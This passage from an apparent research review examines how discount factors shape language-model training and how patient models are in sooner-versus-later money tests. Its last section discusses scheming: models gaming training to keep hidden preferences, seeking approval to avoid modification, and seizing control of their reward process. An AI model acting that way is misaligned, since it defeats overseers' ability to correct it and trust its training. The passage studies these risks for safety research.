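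They also tried discounting only when all eight attempts at a task had succeeded. The smallest model did about as well as without discounting, but the other two models' completion rates were each more than four points lower. The 9-billion-parameter model also used fewer turns on hard tasks and succeeded less often on them. It seems to have learned a general habit of taking fewer turns from tasks where short attempts were enough, and applied it to tasks that needed more.

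Ma and colleagues add together two kinds of credit, one that compares whole attempts and one that compares turns. With γ = 0.95 they discounted only the second, so the two no longer trained the model toward the same goal. That conflict may have caused some of the damage.

### Waste or work?

Liu and colleagues criticize GRPO for removing the incentive to finish quickly, while Ma and colleagues see that incentive as a penalty on extra turns. Their results are compatible because an extra turn has different effects in the two tasks. At γ = 0.95, one more turn is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/0.95, so an agent with a 50% chance would need to raise it above 52.6%. In the guessing game, a player who uses binary search doesn't need a seventh turn, so the penalty only discourages bad play. In AppWorld, looking up one more detail or checking that an alarm is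 really off may raise the chance of success by only a percentage point or two. The penalty then discourages useful work, and a difficult task may need many such turns.

A single γ discounts both kinds of step equally. Developers who want to save tokens can follow Ayoub and colleagues and lower γ only until undiscounted accuracy starts to fall, which keeps accuracy as the goal. But the test has to include difficult tasks, because the smallest model in AppWorld would have passed a test of easy ones.

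Ding and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four per-turn discount factors, and its average scores on two sets of maths problems were 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1. With at most three turns, a factor of 0.9 leaves the first turn with at least 81% of the credit, so the model had little to gain by stopping early. The difference in scores between 0.9 and 1 is too small to establish that mild discounting helped.

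### Abandoning ideas too soon

Discounting can also change how a model reasons before it reaches an answer. Yeo and colleagues varied the per-token discount factor γ on the correctness reward while training a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 57.8% with γ = 1, 55.2% with γ = 0.999 and 47.9% with γ = 0.99. The model had scored 50.4% before reinforcement learning, so training with γ = 0.99 reduced its accuracy.

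At lower values of γ, the model also used the word "alternatively" more often, which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign that it was switching to a new approach. It quickly gave up on approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only a few tokens just before the answer received much credit, so training undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since with γ = 0.99 a step 500 tokens before the answer gets less than 1% of the credit, and the model could write more than 14,000 tokens.

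The same experiments included a penalty for repeating phrases, with its own discount factor. When the correctness reward had γ = 1, lowering the penalty's factor from 1 to 0.999 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7% to 58.0%. A repetition is a local mistake, so it helps to focus the penalty on the tokens that caused it, whereas a correct answer may depend on an idea from thousands of tokens earlier. Yeo and colleagues concluded that different rewards need different discount factors, based on which tokens should get credit rather than how much the future matters.

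### Tokens and turns are not days

The discount factors in these experiments can't be compared directly because they apply to different units. Yeo and colleagues applied a factor of 0.999 to every token, while Ma and colleagues applied 0.95 to every turn. If a turn contains 500 tokens, 0.999 per token amounts to about 0.61 per turn, a much steeper discount than 0.95.

Neither unit measures calendar time. A turn in which an agent waits all night for a program to finish counts the same as one that takes a second. "Sell the shares this week" and "keep the shares for thirty years" take about the same number of tokens, so a lower γ, which rewards brevity, doesn't directly favor either. Learning to finish a task in 24 turns instead of 31 doesn't by itself teach a model to prefer $100 today to $110 next month. Yeo and colleagues compare their model's short-term thinking to a failure to delay gratification,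 but the delay in their experiment was a number of tokens within a single answer. None of these experiments tested whether training a model to finish quickly also changes how it chooses between sooner and later benefits.

The discount factor γ hardly matters for consequences that take months or years, because they come after the episode ends. They can influence training only through the predictions of the person or model that scores the response, so how heavily that scorer weights distant consequences matters more than γ.

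## How patient are language models when they choose between sooner and later?

Most research on how language models weigh sooner benefits against later ones uses the tests that psychologists and economists give to people. Some studies found models less patient than people, others found them several times more patient, and a few found no consistent attitude to delay.

### How choices become a discount rate

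The simplest test is a choice between two payments. A model that takes $50 today over $100 in 180 days values the later payment at less than $50 today. A researcher can find the indifference point, where the two payments are equally good to the model, by changing one of the sums until the model switches. If it switches when today's payment reaches $78, it gives money 180 days away a weight of 0.78. Indifference points at several delays form a discount curve.

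Psychologists often describe the curve by the k in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay in days. The Kirby questionnaire, a standard test for people, estimates k from 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. One choice is between $31 today and $85 in seven days. The two are worth the same to a person whose k is (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25, so taking the $31 implies a higher k and waiting implies a lower one. The other choices have different thresholds, and the person's score is the k that fits the most answers.

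These values of k are small because they are measured per day. With a k of 0.0016, $100 in 180 days is worth 100/1.288, or about $78 today. With a k of 0.013, it is worth 100/3.34, or about $30.

Economists also use structural estimates. They have the model play a game where the best strategy depends on patience, then calculate which discount factor would make its play optimal. This calculation assumes that the model is trying to play optimally.

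### Patient on the questionnaire

Goli and Singh (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, and found both models less patient than people. GPT-3.5 tended to take the earlier payment whatever the amounts. Ross and colleagues (2024) also found that models discounted more steeply than people do. Later models have given very different answers, so these early results are now mainly of historical interest.

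In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the Kirby questionnaire to a Gemini model, a Claude model and two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The human figures come from Kirby's original study of heroin users and people who didn't use drugs.

| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 in 180 days |
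|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $69 |
| People who didn't use drugs | 0.013 | $30 |
| Qwen3-8B in the role of a heroin user | 0.0025 | $69 |
| Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin user | 0.0041 | $58 |
| Heroin users | 0.025 | $18 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues summarise this as discount rates three to eight times lower than those of ordinary people. The figure of three comes from Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user. Without that role, the models' values of k were five to eight times lower than people's.

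A k of 0.0016 is patient only in relative terms, since over a year it amounts to a discount rate of 58%, far more than banks usually pay in interest. The prompt also told the two Qwen models that they were a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so their scores partly reflect predictions of how such a person would choose.

### Less patient on closer inspection

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested the two Qwen models more closely. For each of the 27 questions, they kept today's payment and the delay fixed and searched for the exact size of the later payment at which the model changed its answer, up to 20 times today's payment.

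Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions. The median k at those points was 0.018, about seven times the model's questionnaire score and higher than the figure for ordinary people. Its k reached 0.657 on one question. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8, with a median k of 0.057.

The two tests can give such different results without any single answer contradicting another. A model that waits a week for $85 when it could have $31 today shows only that its k is below 0.25 on that question. If it would refuse to wait for $60, its k is above 0.13, but the questionnaire doesn't include that offer. A low score therefore shows that the model usually waited when the later payment was generous, but gives much less information about how generous the payment had to be.

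Brief reasoning made Qwen3-4B less willing to wait. When prompted to think before answering, it had a switching point on only 10 questions. On one of the others, it chose $31 today over $620 in seven days "because it provides immediate access to the money". That choice implies a k above 2.7, compared with the 0.0025 the model had scored on the questionnaire. At a k of 2.7, $100 in 180 days would be worth about 20 cents today.

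The written reasoning often had little to do with the choice. In the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, then chose the later payment when it rose to $925. It gave almost the same argument for taking the money now both times. A person might also switch at $925, but could presumably give a reason for waiting.

The search assumes that a model that waits for one sum would also wait for any larger sum. If the model's answers switch back and forth as the sum rises, the search settles on one of several switching points, and the estimated k is partly arbitrary. Such switching would also be further evidence that the model has no stable discount rate.

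### Do the choices follow a curve?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found more orderly results in *Utility Engineering*. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a smooth curve to the choices to estimate the later sum at which the model was indifferent between the two options. GPT-4o's discount curve closely followed a hyperbola, and an exponential curve fitted it poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse.

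This is strikingly similar to people's choices, which also look roughly hyperbolic. But Mazeika and colleagues left models without consistent discount curves out of their main analysis, so their result describes the shape of the curve only among models that have a consistent one, and doesn't show how common such models are.

They also interpret the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone can't establish that, because the weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbola with a k of 0.1 per month leaves only 14% of a payment's weight after 60 months, whereas an exponential curve at 1% per month leaves 55%.

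*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models require more compensation for a longer wait, a more basic property than following a particular discount curve. The study used sums below $100 and delays of up to 180 days. For each model, it estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment changed with the delay and with the premium, the percentage by which the later payment exceeded the earlier one.

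Most of the models failed this test. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, as it required a larger premium for a longer delay. Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for longer delays, as if waiting were a benefit. No discount factor below 1 produces that pattern, whether the discounting is exponential or hyperbolic.

Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem, although it helped a lot elsewhere. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a gamble and a certain sum, reasoning made it choose the option with the higher expected value almost every time, so it could evidently do the arithmetic for a simple money decision. But its choices about delay remained disorderly, and even Qwen3-8B required different premiums for waiting with reasoning switched on and off.

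### Why a β of 0.8 is not a human-like preference

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford, had language models play a job-search game. They told each model that it was unemployed and received a fixed daily benefit. Each day it also got a job offer at some daily wage. It could accept and earn that wage every day for life, or refuse, collect the benefit and see another offer the next day. They also told it the chance of dying in any period.

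A patient worker should be choosy, because a better job pays off for years. Suppose the benefit is $100 a day, tomorrow's offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200, and there is no risk of death. The lowest wage worth accepting, w, is the one that makes accepting and waiting equally good:

w = 100(1 − β) + β(½ × 200 + ½ × w)

This gives w = 100/(1 − β/2). A worker with a daily β of 0.2 should accept anything above $111, and one with a β of 0.8 anything above $167. With a β of 0.99992, which matches an annual discount rate of about 3%, the worker should hold out for about $200.

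Cook and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and inferred each model's β from the wage at which it started accepting offers. The average estimates were between 0.2 and 0.8. For nearly all the models, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, so the same model could have an estimated β of 0.3 under one set of wages and 0.7 under another. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer, which essentially no β could explain.

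In the job-search prompt, a period is a day. A β of 0.8 would be unremarkable over a year, where it corresponds to a discount rate of 25%, but at 0.8 per day, money a week away keeps 21% of its value and money 30 days away keeps about 0.12%. Someone with that preference would rather have $2 today than $1,000 next month. A k of 0.25 would describe them better than the 0.013 of Kirby's ordinary respondents, but even 0.25 understates their impatience at longer delays, because exponential discounting at 0.8 per day gets far more severe as the delay grows.

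Cook and colleagues agree that the estimates don't match human discount factors well, although they describe Gemma 3, a Google model, as considerably closer to people. That closeness is doubtful because the discount factors are daily. Even with a β of 0.95 per day, a payment 30 days away keeps only 21% of its value.

The prompt also told the models to maximise their lifetime income. A worker with that goal has no reason to discount future income, apart from the chance of death. A low estimated discount factor may therefore show only that the model played badly, rather than that it prefers early money.

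A simple rule of thumb could produce the same numbers. In the table below, an imaginary worker accepts any wage above the average offer and never thinks about time. The last column shows the β that an economist would infer.

| Daily benefit | Possible offers | Accepts wages above | Inferred β |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 or $200 | $150 | 0.67 |
| $50 | $100 or $200 | $150 | 0.80 |
| $100 | $150 or $250 | $200 | 0.80 |

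The worker's rule is the same in every row, but the inferred β changes with the benefit and the wages. The β estimated for the models changed in a similar way. In six of the seven models for which Cook and colleagues report the effects on β, a higher average wage clearly raised the estimate, and in four of them a higher benefit clearly lowered it. If β measured a fixed degree of patience, neither should have affected it. This suggests that the models were using something other than a stable discount factor, though it doesn't prove that they used the rule in the table.

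### Recognising the textbook problem

The game is a version of the job-search model that the economist John McCall published in 1970, and many of the models recognised it. Cook and colleagues therefore wrote two disguised versions with the same mathematics. In one, the model owned an item and received offers to buy it. In the other, the item was a financial asset that paid a regular dividend.

The job-search wording raised the average estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.15 to 0.46 in four models compared with the asset version. It lowered the estimate by 0.38 in Microsoft's Phi 4 and by 0.52 in OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and made no difference in Phi 4 Reasoning Plus.

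Cook and colleagues suggest that knowledge of McCall's solution makes most of the models look more patient than they are. That is plausible for a model that recalls that job seekers should hold out for a good wage. It is a weaker explanation for Phi 4 and OLMo 2, because the same knowledge would have to make them accept worse jobs. The three stories also differ in ways other than how well known they are. People may have different ideas about how long to look for work and how long to hold an investment, and the models could have learned those ideas without recalling any economics.

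### Instructions and roles

If a model's patience depends on the wording of a prompt, a user might be able to set it by asking. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They gave each model a list of eight choices between sooner and later payments, with sums of about 20 cents a few weeks apart, and asked at which question it would first switch to the later payment. The answer gave a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the results.

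A model that fully followed both instructions would show a difference of 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and xAI's grok-3-mini, both of which reason before they answer, came close. Some models shifted in the opposite direction, including GPT-4o, which discounted more steeply after being told to think about the future. The larger grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B gave scattered answers to the same question, so we can infer little about how patient either model is.

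The scale was also too coarse to detect real patience. The payments in the sample question are three weeks apart, and over that period even the maximum score of 0.95 amounts to an annual discount rate of more than 140%. A model that would wait for 5% a year would get the same score as one that would wait only for 100%.

DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when asked to imagine a national disaster. They also chose later payments when told to act as an AI assistant. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that these models have internalised a future orientation for themselves. A simpler explanation is that they chose what an AI assistant would be expected to choose, as they did when playing a finance minister. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe had no clear effect on any of them.

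Role descriptions had little effect in the job-search game. They explained about 1% to 6% of the variation in responses, although Cook and colleagues had expected some of them to suggest more patience or more tolerance of risk.

Giving a model a role can even have the opposite of the expected effect. On the ordinary questionnaire, playing a heroin user raised k by about 60% in both Qwen models, not far from the doubling that Kirby found in people. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to reason first in this role, it chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions, often because waiting would help with its recovery. It even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control. The model was playing a patient determined to get better, which is a reasonable reading of the prompt but the opposite of what Kirby measured.

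### The order of the options

In the largest test of wording, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each of 30 models 960 versions of one investment decision. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). The researchers also varied the order of the options, the labels and the surrounding story. Most versions also included an instruction to choose whatever brought the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so the right answer doesn't depend on patience.

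The second and third columns of the table show how often five of the models chose the larger sum when the prompt stated no period. The last column shows how often they correctly chose the $20,000 when it was the only sum that could arrive in time.

| Model | Chose larger sum when it came second | Chose larger sum when it came first | Correct with a period of 1 to 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 50% |
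| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | at least 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | at least 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | at least 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | at least 95% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option was listed second, so the 55% rate at which it chose the larger sum, averaged over both orders, doesn't show moderate patience. It handled deadlines almost perfectly, so it understood when the money would arrive. The small Qwen model, by contrast, reliably preferred the larger sum when it was free to choose. With a deadline of one to five years, it almost always picked the option listed first, so its 50% score averages opposite choices in the two orders.

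Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that the Claude models got the deadlines right by using a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early payment", without real reasoning. This fits the data for the two smaller Claude models, whose answers depended on the order of the options again when the period was 20 or 50 years. The criticism seems unfair to Opus 4.7, which kept choosing the larger sum at 20 and 50 years in either order. The larger sum arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at that point.

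### Looking for patience inside a model

A stable preference might leave a trace inside the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for one in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text through 36 layers. Their main method was activation patching, in which they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied some of its internal values from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed.

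In one pair, the prompts differed only in a sentence that set a period of eight months. The model took $20,000 in six months when the sentence was included and $500,000 in ten years when it wasn't. Copying the values that entered layer 20 had little effect on the choice, but copying those that entered layer 24 reversed it completely. Several other methods pointed to the later half of the network, especially the part of layer 24 that carries information from earlier words to later ones. A simple classifier given only the values in layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy.

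Most of this evidence concerns how the model handles a stated deadline, not how patient it is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had only ten pairs in which neither prompt mentioned a deadline, and in those the effect was weaker and came mostly from layers 21 and 22. These layers aren't specific to time, since a classifier could use them to tell with about 95% accuracy whether an earlier step in a chain of arithmetic had gone wrong. The evidence therefore doesn't point to a separate "patience centre" that an engineer could inspect.

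They also tried to change the model's preference by altering its internal activations, a technique known as steering. Using 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers, they calculated how the activations for long-term answers differed on average from those for short-term ones, then added a multiple of that difference while the model was running. At the best setting, the probability of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one, averaged per token, rose by a factor of about 3.4. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. Larger multiples reduced the quality of the text.

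This is a real effect on what the model is likely to write, but it comes from 20 test prompts and one small model. Because the score measured only how probable each answer's text was, it doesn't show whether the model would now wait longer for a given sum, and nobody can convert it into a change in k.

Cook and colleagues used a similar technique in the job-search game, where they could observe the effect on β. Steering moved Phi 4's β over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. An adjustment built from prompts about risk worked about as well as one built from prompts about patience, so even when steering changed the estimate, it wasn't clear that patience had changed.

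### One discount rate or several habits?

For the Qwen models, a discount rate measured with one test predicts the results of another poorly, which suggests that they don't have a single rate. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire score was a k of 0.0025, which makes $20,000 in six months worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years worth about $9,900. At that rate it should take the $20,000, but when the investment prompt stated no deadline, it chose the $100,000 about 97% of the time.

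That failure isn't decisive, because people also discount large sums less steeply than small ones. But the tests also give conflicting results about which model is more orderly. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B had the most sensible pattern of choices, while Qwen3-4B's pattern was backwards. In the search for switching points, Qwen3-4B had a switching point on nearly every question, while Qwen3-8B had one on fewer than a third.

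Differences between models explain some of the conflict in the wider literature. GPT-3.5, Phi 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 have little in common beyond being language models, so there is no reason to expect them to be equally patient. The tests also require different skills. A Kirby question takes one comparison, while the job-search game requires planning over an endless series of offers, which even a very patient model can do badly.

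All the measured discount rates come from choices about money, and even an impatient person who can save and borrow should wait for a safe payment that grows faster than the interest rate. A model that has learned ordinary financial advice might therefore look patient without having any preference about when wellbeing occurs. Interest can't be the whole explanation, since a rate of 5% a year corresponds to a k of about 0.00014, less than a tenth of the lowest score on the questionnaire. But these tests can't separate the effect of what models have learned about interest from pure time preference.

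The strongest evidence for a single discount rate comes from larger models. GPT-4o's choices over five years lay close to one smooth curve. In the investment test without a deadline, GPT-5.4 chose a later $100,000 over an earlier $20,000 in 62.5% of prompts, and always chose the later amount when it was $300,000 or $500,000. Someone with an annual discount rate of about 18% would be indifferent between the $20,000 and the $100,000. For the $300,000, that rate is about 33%. GPT-5.4's answers are what we would expect from a slightly noisy chooser with a rate a little below 18%, and they seldom depended on the order of the options.

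This is only one decision with three different sums. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar but weaker response to the size of the payment, and nobody has reported looking for switching points in either model. There is good evidence that the small models have several habits that depend on the context, such as taking the first option, repeating a phrase about immediate access to money, or acting out a role. The strongest models these researchers tested probably have a stable leaning towards larger, later sums. They may also have a single discount rate, but this is unproven. A figure such as k = 0.0016 describes how a model answered one set of questions under one prompt, and it would be unwise to assume that the model will be equally patient when it manages a pension or decides whether to repair a roof.

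## Does a model come to care only about the period its training rewarded?

A training objective and the model it produces can have different horizons. In the usual set-up, a language model never sees γ or the formula for the reward. It writes responses, and the training program adjusts its parameters so that the higher-scoring ones become more likely. What the model ends up caring about depends on those adjustments and on everything it learned earlier. ("Caring about" an outcome means here only that the model tends to choose actions because of their effect on it.)

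In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an agent that is rewarded for each gold coin it collects within ten minutes. The agent could learn to want as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible ever. If both aims lead to the same behavior in training, they earn the same reward, so the updates don't favor either one. The aims would lead to different behavior if the agent could spend eight of its ten minutes building a mine that produces coins next week. An agent with the longer-term aim would build the mine, collect fewer coins within the ten minutes and earn less reward, so the updates would discourage that aim. If training never offers a choice like this, the longer-term aim can survive.

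The agent may not be pursuing reward at all. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose, for example, getting the reward without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. A high training score doesn't show that preference, because the pizza and the reward usually come together in training.

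A model could acquire a time preference from at least four sources: human writing, raters who judge a reply immediately, the reward and the point where the episode ends, and written instructions about long-term interests.

### Human writing

In a study by Mazyaki and colleagues, one model chose 17 cents over 20 cents paid three weeks later, but chose the 20 cents when the earlier payment fell to 16. When asked why it had switched, it replied that people often show hyperbolic discounting. But the delays were the same in every question, so an exponential discounter could have switched at the same point, and the switch isn't evidence of hyperbolic discounting. The model had learned how economists describe people's choices, but its own choice may have had another cause.

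GPT-4o's discount curve is better evidence for this route, because it had roughly the shape of a human one. Human writing could also explain why measured patience changes so much with the prompt. It includes both pension advice and advertisements for payday loans, and a model that imitates whichever seems to fit will look patient in one context and impatient in another. A model can also adopt the time horizon of a character it plays. A chatbot trained on single replies may plan years ahead while playing a chief executive.

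### Raters who want an answer now

Cook and colleagues, the economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford who ran the job-search game, suspect that training for user satisfaction makes models impatient. Users tend to like an assistant that gives an adequate answer directly, using limited information and asking few follow-up questions. A model trained to please them might therefore learn to act quickly and decisively, and do the same when making economic decisions.

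This is a conjecture, and the experiment didn't test it. The experiment didn't include versions of the models without the training in question, and the low discount factors it estimated may reflect poor play. The argument also moves from one kind of delay to another, since finishing a conversation sooner isn't the same as wanting money sooner.

The evidence that this kind of training changes a model's attitude to risk is firmer. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models on several standard tasks. In one, a model with $10 chose how much to bet on an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a model that didn't mind risk would bet everything. Some models did, while others bet little or nothing.

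Ouyang and colleagues then trained five of the models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%. The caution persisted even when they told the models to be more risk-loving. Comparing the models before and after the extra training gives much better evidence that the training caused the caution than a correlation across different companies' models would.

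Risk attitude may affect patience. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a direction in models' internal activations that ordered their choices between lotteries from cautious to bold. Pushing a model towards caution along this direction raised its implied discount rate, and pushing it towards boldness lowered it. People who avoid risk, by contrast, tend to be more patient. One possible explanation is that a cautious model treats a later payment as one that might never arrive.

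These two results suggest that training a model to be harmless could make it less patient, but nobody has shown that it does. Ouyang and colleagues used only single-period decisions, so they did not measure how the models respond to delay. Leng and Nguyen altered activations, not training. Harmlessness training also changes more than risk attitude, and a model that learns to give responsible advice might recommend saving more often. A simple test would be to give the same five models a questionnaire about sooner and later payments before and after the extra training.

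### The experiment that is missing

Researchers could test whether a model adopts its training horizon by training copies of it with different episode lengths or discount factors (γ), then asking every copy the same questions about money now versus money later. No published study appears to have done this. The researchers who varied γ in language-model training measured accuracy, response length and number of turns.

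Steering studies address this question indirectly, because they change a model after its training. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) steered Qwen3-32B along a direction that separated short-term from long-term answers. This strongly changed how large a later payment had to be before the model would wait. Steering could make the model more patient or less patient, and it also worked on money questions unlike those used to find the direction. So the model has an internal feature that affects its patience, but the experiment can't show which stage of training produced it.

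The job-search results include an accidental comparison. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus differs from Phi 4 Reasoning mainly in having had extra reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics. The regressions that Cook and colleagues report imply the following values of β at average economic settings:

| Version of the game | Phi 4 Reasoning | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Job search | 0.55 | 0.46 |
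| Financial asset | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The model with more reinforcement learning looks less patient in one story and more patient in the other. These differences are small relative to the spread of the estimates, and nobody varied episode length, but they don't support the idea that training on short tasks makes a model impatient in general.

### Instructions about the long term

Developers also train models to follow written principles, some of which concern the distant future. Carlsmith points out that a company that trains a model to be harmless may use episodes as short as one conversation, but it still wants the model to care about harm that occurs after the episode ends. The model should refuse to help a user with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, and it shouldn't finish a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century from now.

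It is harder to say whether such training creates concern for the future. A model could refuse because the request mentions a bomb, regardless of when people would die. A better test would vary only the date of a harm and check whether the model becomes more willing to help as that date moves further into the future.

Developers can train at least some economic preferences into a model directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from their choices between investments and found all twelve risk averse. They then fine-tuned an open model to each of several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices, each expressed as a single token, closely matched the targets. The same method could presumably install a discount rate that is independent of episode length.

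### What counts as an episode

Defining where an episode ends is harder than it looks. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivised episode. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivised episode is the span over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after training ends. It may be much shorter. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the incentivised episode.

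The period that training rewards can differ from what the developers call an episode. Carlsmith describes an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. Over 100 days, always giving earns about 990 and always taking earns 100. But when David Krueger and colleagues tried this with simple agents in 2020, those trained with basic policy gradients learned to take, because that method credits each action only with rewards from the same day. Giving therefore earns no credit, and the 10 that arrives the next day reinforces whatever the agent does that day.

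Other methods produced different results. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward follows each action, sometimes produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. The agents probably credited each day's action with reward that came from the previous day's action. In a long run of giving, every day brings in 10 from the day before, while in a long run of taking, every day brings in 1. An agent that compares these averages will correctly conclude that giving earns more in this game.

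Selection between agents can also lengthen the incentivised episode. Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, then keeps only the one that does best in the last game. This would favour an agent that sacrificed early games to do better in the last, even if the training updates for each game ignored the others. Krueger and colleagues found that a form of this selection did produce agents that gave up immediate reward for later reward. Engineers exert a weaker form of the same pressure when they compare many training runs and keep the best model.

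A single token is not an episode in this sense either. Carlsmith notes that the standard design of language models gives them an incentive, during pretraining, to do work at one token that helps predict later ones. Developers therefore have to find a model's training horizon by checking which later events can change which updates, not by relying on the name they gave to a unit.

### Why concern might reach past the boundary

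Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the period it rewards. It directly discourages such caring only where later outcomes compete with reward inside the episode.

Simplicity is one reason to expect longer aims. If two aims earn the same reward, training may favour the one that is simpler to represent, and "collect coins" is simpler than "collect coins until 11:59 tonight" because it has no deadline. The argument is weaker for aims between those extremes, and Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

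A simple reward-seeker, though, would care about nothing after the period its training rewarded, even if it didn't track time. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. If such a model aims only for a high score on its present response, nothing that happens after the grading matters to it.

This is a good objection to the claim that training will probably produce long-term goals because they are simple, but it doesn't show that training will avoid them. A reward-seeking model could also have long-term goals, such as high reward for every copy that shares its parameters, including later ones. OpenAI also allows for a model that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations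 that could survive training equally well. Others include wanting influence over how the model behaves in deployment, and wanting something that such influence would bring. Reward alone can't distinguish between aims that lead to the same behaviour in training.

Some short-term rewards depend on predictions about the long term. Suppose an agent adds features to a program, and at the end of each day a manager scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract over the next year. An agent that learns to predict user numbers will score well, and may come to choose features for the sake of next year's users. But it could equally learn to predict the manager's guesses and choose whatever will score well. These aims differ when the agent knows the manager is wrong, for example about a feature that looks impressive but will drive users away. This seems the most plausible of the arguments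 for long-term goals in today's models, because developers want far-sighted work and reward it.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger makes a stranger argument, that training could favour a longer horizon. Suppose an agent is rewarded for collecting coins of every colour but wants only blue ones, so it misses some of the reward. If it began to care about the future, and understood that training would change its aims, it might collect every colour now to keep its preference and act on it later. That would raise its reward, so the updates could reinforce the longer horizon. But a longer horizon wouldn't raise the reward until the agent also understood its training well enough to do this, and the updates might instead remove its preference for blue. The argument is far-fetched for a simple agent, but harder to dismiss for a language model whose training data describes how developers train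 language models.

Far-sighted behaviour isn't proof of a long-term goal either. An agent that wants only today's coins will still arrange a payment for tomorrow if someone gives it coins today for doing so.

### Do longer episodes make a difference?

Carlsmith argues that the same direct pressure applies even when training lasts long enough for the agent to learn from consequences a month away. No training process can punish a model for ignoring the year five trillion, and a model that gives up reward during an episode for the sake of that year will score worse, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month.

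He nevertheless thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model that has to predict the results of its actions a month ahead gets more practice at long-term reasoning and builds better models of the future, which it could use to pursue a long-term goal. He also has an intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but he says it isn't clear how to justify this. The argument from practice is reasonable, but it shows only that the model would be better at pursuing a long-term goal.

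Long episodes are risky even if the model cares only about what happens within them. A month-long episode gives a reward-seeker time to take over the process that assigns its reward and benefit from doing so, which a five-minute episode is unlikely to do.

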